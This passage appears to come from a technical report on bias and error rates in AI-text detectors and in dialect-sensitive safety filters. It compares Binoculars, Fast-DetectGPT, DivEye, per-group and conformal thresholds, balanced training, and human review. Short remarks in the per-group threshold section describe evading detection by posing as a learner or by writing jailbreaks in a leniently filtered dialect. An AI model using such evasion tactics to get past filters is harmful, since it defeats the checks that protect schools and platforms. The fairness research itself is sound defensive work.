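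Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, describe the best-known version, the Binoculars detector. It uses two similar language models that split text into the same tokens. At position $k$, the first model gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $q_k(v)$, and the second gives it $p_k(v)$. The expected surprisal of a text with $N$ tokens is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{v} q_k(v)\,\log p_k(v).$$

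This is the average surprisal under the second model if the first model had chosen each next token. The Binoculars score divides the text's actual mean surprisal under the second model by this value:

$$B = \frac{S}{H}.$$

The detector flags a text if $B$ is below 0.901. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) gives the same ratio with a minus sign, so higher values suggest that a machine wrote the text.

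Hans and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4 passage about a capybara astrophysicist. Its mean surprisal of 2.20 was well above the average for both human and machine text, so a plain perplexity detector would have classified it as human. But $H$ was about 3.0, because the odd subject made every continuation hard to predict. The score was therefore 0.73, and Binoculars correctly flagged the passage.

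The same division can prevent false alarms, though it corrects for a predictable subject better than for a small vocabulary. Suppose one person's essay has a mean surprisal $S$ of 2.5 and another's has 3.0. A plain detector with a threshold of 2.6 would flag only the first. If the expected surprisals $H$ are also 2.5 and 3.0, both essays have a Binoculars score of 1.0 and neither is flagged. But if the first writer keeps choosing the most likely word where many others would fit, $H$ could be 3.0 while $S$ is 2.5. The score is then 0.83, and Binoculars flags the essay.

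Smirnov tested whether normalisation helps people who write formally by measuring how often each score ranks a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one. An unbiased score would do so 50% of the time. The figure was 67.5% for plain mean surprisal, 45.4% for Binoculars and 32.8% for Fast-DetectGPT, which subtracts the expected value and divides by the spread. Fast-DetectGPT seems to overcorrect, which could put informal writers at more risk of false alarms.

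The share of AI text that detectors miss varies widely. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT text with a false positive rate of 0.01%. In Smirnov's test on text from models that the detectors had not seen, Binoculars caught only 15.9%, while a trained classifier caught 96.6% at the same false positive rate. Binoculars also missed much of the AI text in languages such as Urdu, although its false positive rate there stayed low.

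Normalisation might also help jailbreak filters. Random token strings averaged a Binoculars score of about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human text, so a filter could flag high ratios instead of high perplexity. Yang found that models spread their probability more widely over possible next tokens in AAVE, which should raise $H$ along with $S$ and reduce the dialect gap. Hans and colleagues did not test the ratio on jailbreaks or dialects.

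### Tests on second-language essays

Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from a website for learners of English, before and after grammar correction. Accuracy was 99.67% on both versions, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged about one essay in 300. The test had no essays by native speakers for comparison.

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* found much lower accuracy on 1,426 essays by native speakers of German and Spanish. Its detector, DivEye, calculates nine statistics from the surprisal of each token, including the average, the variance and how sharply surprisal changes from one token to the next, and a small classifier combines them. The researchers trained or adjusted each detector on 75% of the essays and an equal number of AI texts, then tested it on the remaining essays. The table also shows the same detectors' accuracy on a mixed benchmark and on legal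 documents.

| Detector | Second-language essays | Mixed benchmark | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 68.3% | 65.5% | 91.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 71.7% | 67.7% | 94.8% |
| DivEye | 82.1% | 78.2% | 99.5% |

All three detectors were slightly more accurate on second-language essays than on the mixed benchmark, so their low accuracy is not evidence of bias against second-language writers. It does not rule out bias either, because the paper reports accuracy rather than false positive rates. If the accuracy figures cover only human essays, the detectors wrongly flagged 32%, 28% and 18% of those essays.

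DivEye's advantage may come partly from training on essays from the same collection, since a classifier with nine features can adapt to that collection more than a single threshold can. Every detector was least accurate on essays by beginners, and accuracy rose with proficiency, so a school with many beginners should not rely on the 82% average.

### A separate threshold for each group

A developer can equalise false positive rates by giving each group its own threshold. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) shows how to choose these thresholds using only a classifier's outputs.

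The English essay scores used earlier illustrate the possible downside. At a threshold of 2.266, a detector flags 5% of native essays and about 27% of second-language essays. Lowering the threshold to 1.858 reduces the second-language rate to 5%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI essays have an average score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.35, regardless of who submits them.

| Rule | Honest native essays flagged | Honest second-language essays flagged | AI essays from native speakers caught | AI essays from second-language writers caught |
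|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.266 for everyone | 5% | 27% | 78% | 78% |
| 2.266 for native speakers, 1.858 for second-language writers | 5% | 5% | 78% | 34% |
| 1.858 for everyone | 0.5% | 5% | 34% | 34% |

Setting a separate threshold for each group removes the gap in false alarms, but the detector then misses about two-thirds of the AI essays that second-language writers hand in. Applying the stricter threshold to everyone protects second-language writers equally well without recording anyone's group, but the detector then also misses more of the AI essays that native speakers hand in.

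People can also exploit the more lenient threshold. A native speaker who falsely claims to be a second-language writer cuts the chance of being caught from 78% to 34%. If software infers the group from the text, a student can ask a chatbot to write like a learner. An attacker could write jailbreaks in whichever dialect has the more lenient threshold.

Errors in assigning people to groups weaken the protection. If the software mistakes a random one in five second-language writers for native speakers, those writers still face a 27% false positive rate, which raises the group's average from 5% to about 9%.

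The law may also limit the use of separate thresholds for different groups. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveal ethnic origin or health, which could affect a system that records dialect or autism. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not cover essay detectors, but people can object to separate thresholds there on the same ground, because two identical essays could get different verdicts depending on who wrote them. The counterargument is that a shared threshold already gives honest writers unequal chances of a false accusation. Which objection matters more depends partly on whether a flag leads to further review or to punishment.

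FairOPT, a method by Jung and colleagues, groups texts by their features rather than by who wrote them. The features are length, formality, positive or negative sentiment, and a personality type that software infers from the writing, and the method learns a threshold for each of the 60 combinations. Across nine detectors, the average gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates fell from 95 to 43 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 63.8% to 63.4%.

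These figures are hard to interpret. Half the test texts were AI-written, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. A gap of 43 points is still very large, but the test set had only about 40 human texts per combination on average, so chance alone would make the highest and lowest rates differ widely. The study did not test whether the method reduces false alarms for second-language writers or dialect speakers.

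### Group-conditional conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that limits the false positive rate without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The group-conditional version repeats these steps for each group:

1. Collect $n$ human-written texts from the group that the detector has not seen in training.
2. Score them so that a higher score means more machine-like.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, $\alpha$.
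4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Flag a new text from the group only if its score is above the threshold.

With 199 texts and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 190th lowest score. A new human text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, and only ten are above the threshold, so its chance of a false flag is at most 5%.

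This limit is an average over possible calibration samples. With any one sample of 199 texts, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. A strict limit also requires many texts from the group, at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%. With fewer, the position used in step 4 is beyond the last score, so the detector can never flag any of the group's texts, including those written by AI.

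*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with text length as the group. A single conformal threshold for all lengths controlled false alarms but missed most machine-written texts when the limit on false alarms was strict. In the paper's data, longer texts tended to have higher scores, so a threshold that suited long texts was too high for short ones. Separate thresholds for each range of lengths recovered some of the lost detection.

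They calibrated on 5,000 human texts and tested on 2,500 others from the same collection, so the tests do not show what happens when the writers change. Length is also only one way to group texts, and a 5% limit on false alarms for essays of 300 to 400 words can still allow a much higher rate among second-language writers of such essays. Protecting these writers requires calibration texts from second-language writers and a way to recognise which new texts are theirs, which brings back the problems of separate thresholds.

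### Balanced training data

If a classifier was trained on too little harmless text in a dialect, the most direct fix is to add more. After their dialect audit, Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining the kind of model behind NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter that over-flagged Chicano English and AAVE. They kept the size of the training set fixed, varied the share of dialect prompts and repeated each experiment ten times. They put all versions of each prompt in the same set, either training or test, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a rewrite of a prompt it was trained on.

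They compared three training methods. Ordinary training draws examples at random. Balanced sampling draws equally often from 12 groups, one of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts for SAE and for each of the five dialects. GroupDRO adds an objective that concentrates training on the group the classifier currently handles worst. The table gives the average gap in false positive rates between the dialects and SAE, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

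| SAE share of training data | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 ± 7.4 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 99.5% | 5.2 ± 6.8 | 3.0 ± 5.6 | 2.9 ± 5.9 |
| 99% | 0.12 ± 0.25 | 0.06 ± 0.15 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| 97.5% | 0.19 ± 0.33 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training set, the average gap was below 0.2 points whichever method the researchers used. The set had about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is only about 40 dialect prompts, or eight per dialect.

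At 0.5%, or about 20 dialect prompts, balanced sampling cut the average gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points. Kim and colleagues recommend balanced sampling as the most practical option when dialect data are scarce. But the gap appeared in only some runs, and with only ten runs, a difference of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The drop from 11.5 points to almost zero is much larger than chance would explain.

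The test was also very easy. With 1% dialect text, the retrained classifiers were more than 99.9% accurate, while the original NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless SAE prompts. The harmless prompts came from captions of everyday photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky requests, so the classifiers may have learned to tell the two sources apart. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. Forty prompts might help much less with dialect that people write themselves, or with requests that are hard to judge.

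Balancing has drawbacks even when it causes no measurable loss in catching harmful prompts. A developer would have to pay people to collect and label the dialect text. If those people mistake harmless dialect for abuse, adding the mislabeled examples would reinforce the bias.

More data may help less when a detector's most useful signal also causes its false alarms. Smirnov tried training AI-text detectors to ignore predictability. In one experiment, detection of familiar AI text barely changed, but AUROC on text from other models fell from 0.94 to 0.36, worse than guessing. Smirnov says the only way around this problem is to train on labelled examples of formal human writing, though according to an appendix, some detectors still flagged formal essays too often after such training.

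### Using likelihood only to trigger a second check

A monitor can use likelihood only to choose which texts get a second check, so that no one is refused or accused because of the score alone. Suppose the first check wrongly flags 5% of native essays and 27% of second-language essays. If the second check wrongly confirms 2% of those flagged essays in each group, the final false alarm rates are 0.1% and about 0.5%. The gap falls from 22 percentage points to less than half a point, but second-language writers are still about five times as likely to be wrongly accused.

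The second check must use different evidence from the first. If it wrongly confirms 10% of the flagged second-language essays and 2% of the flagged native ones, the final false-alarm rates are 2.7% and 0.1%, a ratio of 27. Adding more detectors may not help. Smirnov found that eight detectors responded partly to the same feature, and that two ways of combining them wrongly flagged 19.8% and 17.8% of formal essays, compared with 7.6% for the best single detector. Drafts of the essay or a conversation with the student would be more independent evidence.

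A second check also misses some of the AI text the first one caught. If the first finds 78% of AI essays and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches about 70%. For a chatbot, the extra check takes time and computing power, and users in the over-flagged group have to wait for it more often.

### Human review and appeals

People can judge the intent and context of a possibly harmful message if they understand the dialect. They are less useful for recognising AI text by its style. The three experienced judges in the study by Stowe and colleagues were right only about half the time.

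Human review also takes a lot of staff time. If a service handles 10 million harmless messages a day and wrongly flags 0.1%, reviewers must read 10,000 of them. At two minutes each, this would take about 42 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers would also read more private messages from the over-flagged group, so human review can reduce wrongful refusals while creating an unequal loss of privacy.

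Appeals require less reviewing because reviewers see only the cases that people contest, but they can widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 native writers and 274 of 1,000 second-language writers. If half of the wrongly flagged native writers and a fifth of the wrongly flagged second-language writers appeal, and all of them succeed, 25 native writers and 219 second-language writers remain wrongly flagged. The second-language writers' rate rises from 5.5 to 8.8 times the native writers' rate. A school or company can reduce this risk by reviewing every serious case without waiting for an appeal, delaying any penalty until the review is complete, and accepting appeals in the writer's first language.

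### Choosing a repair

The audit results can suggest which repair to try first.

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gap nearly disappears among texts of equal length | One group writes shorter texts | Separate thresholds by length |
| Groups differ in mean surprisal but not in its ratio to expected surprisal | Some subjects or genres are more predictable | Score normalisation |
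| Typing errors raise scores about as much as dialect does | The monitor has seen too little unusual text | More of the group's ordinary writing in the training data or the normal collection |
| Dialect raises scores but typing errors do not | The classifier associates the dialect with harm | Equal shares of harmful examples in each dialect |
| Graders who know the dialect disagree with the original labels | The labels are biased | New labels, then retraining |

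None of these repairs can fully separate human and AI texts that look alike to the detector. When set to catch 90% of AI text from unfamiliar models, one of Smirnov's detectors also flagged 69% of formal human essays from a collection outside its training data. A school with such a detector can accept missing more AI essays or stop using the score as evidence against a student.
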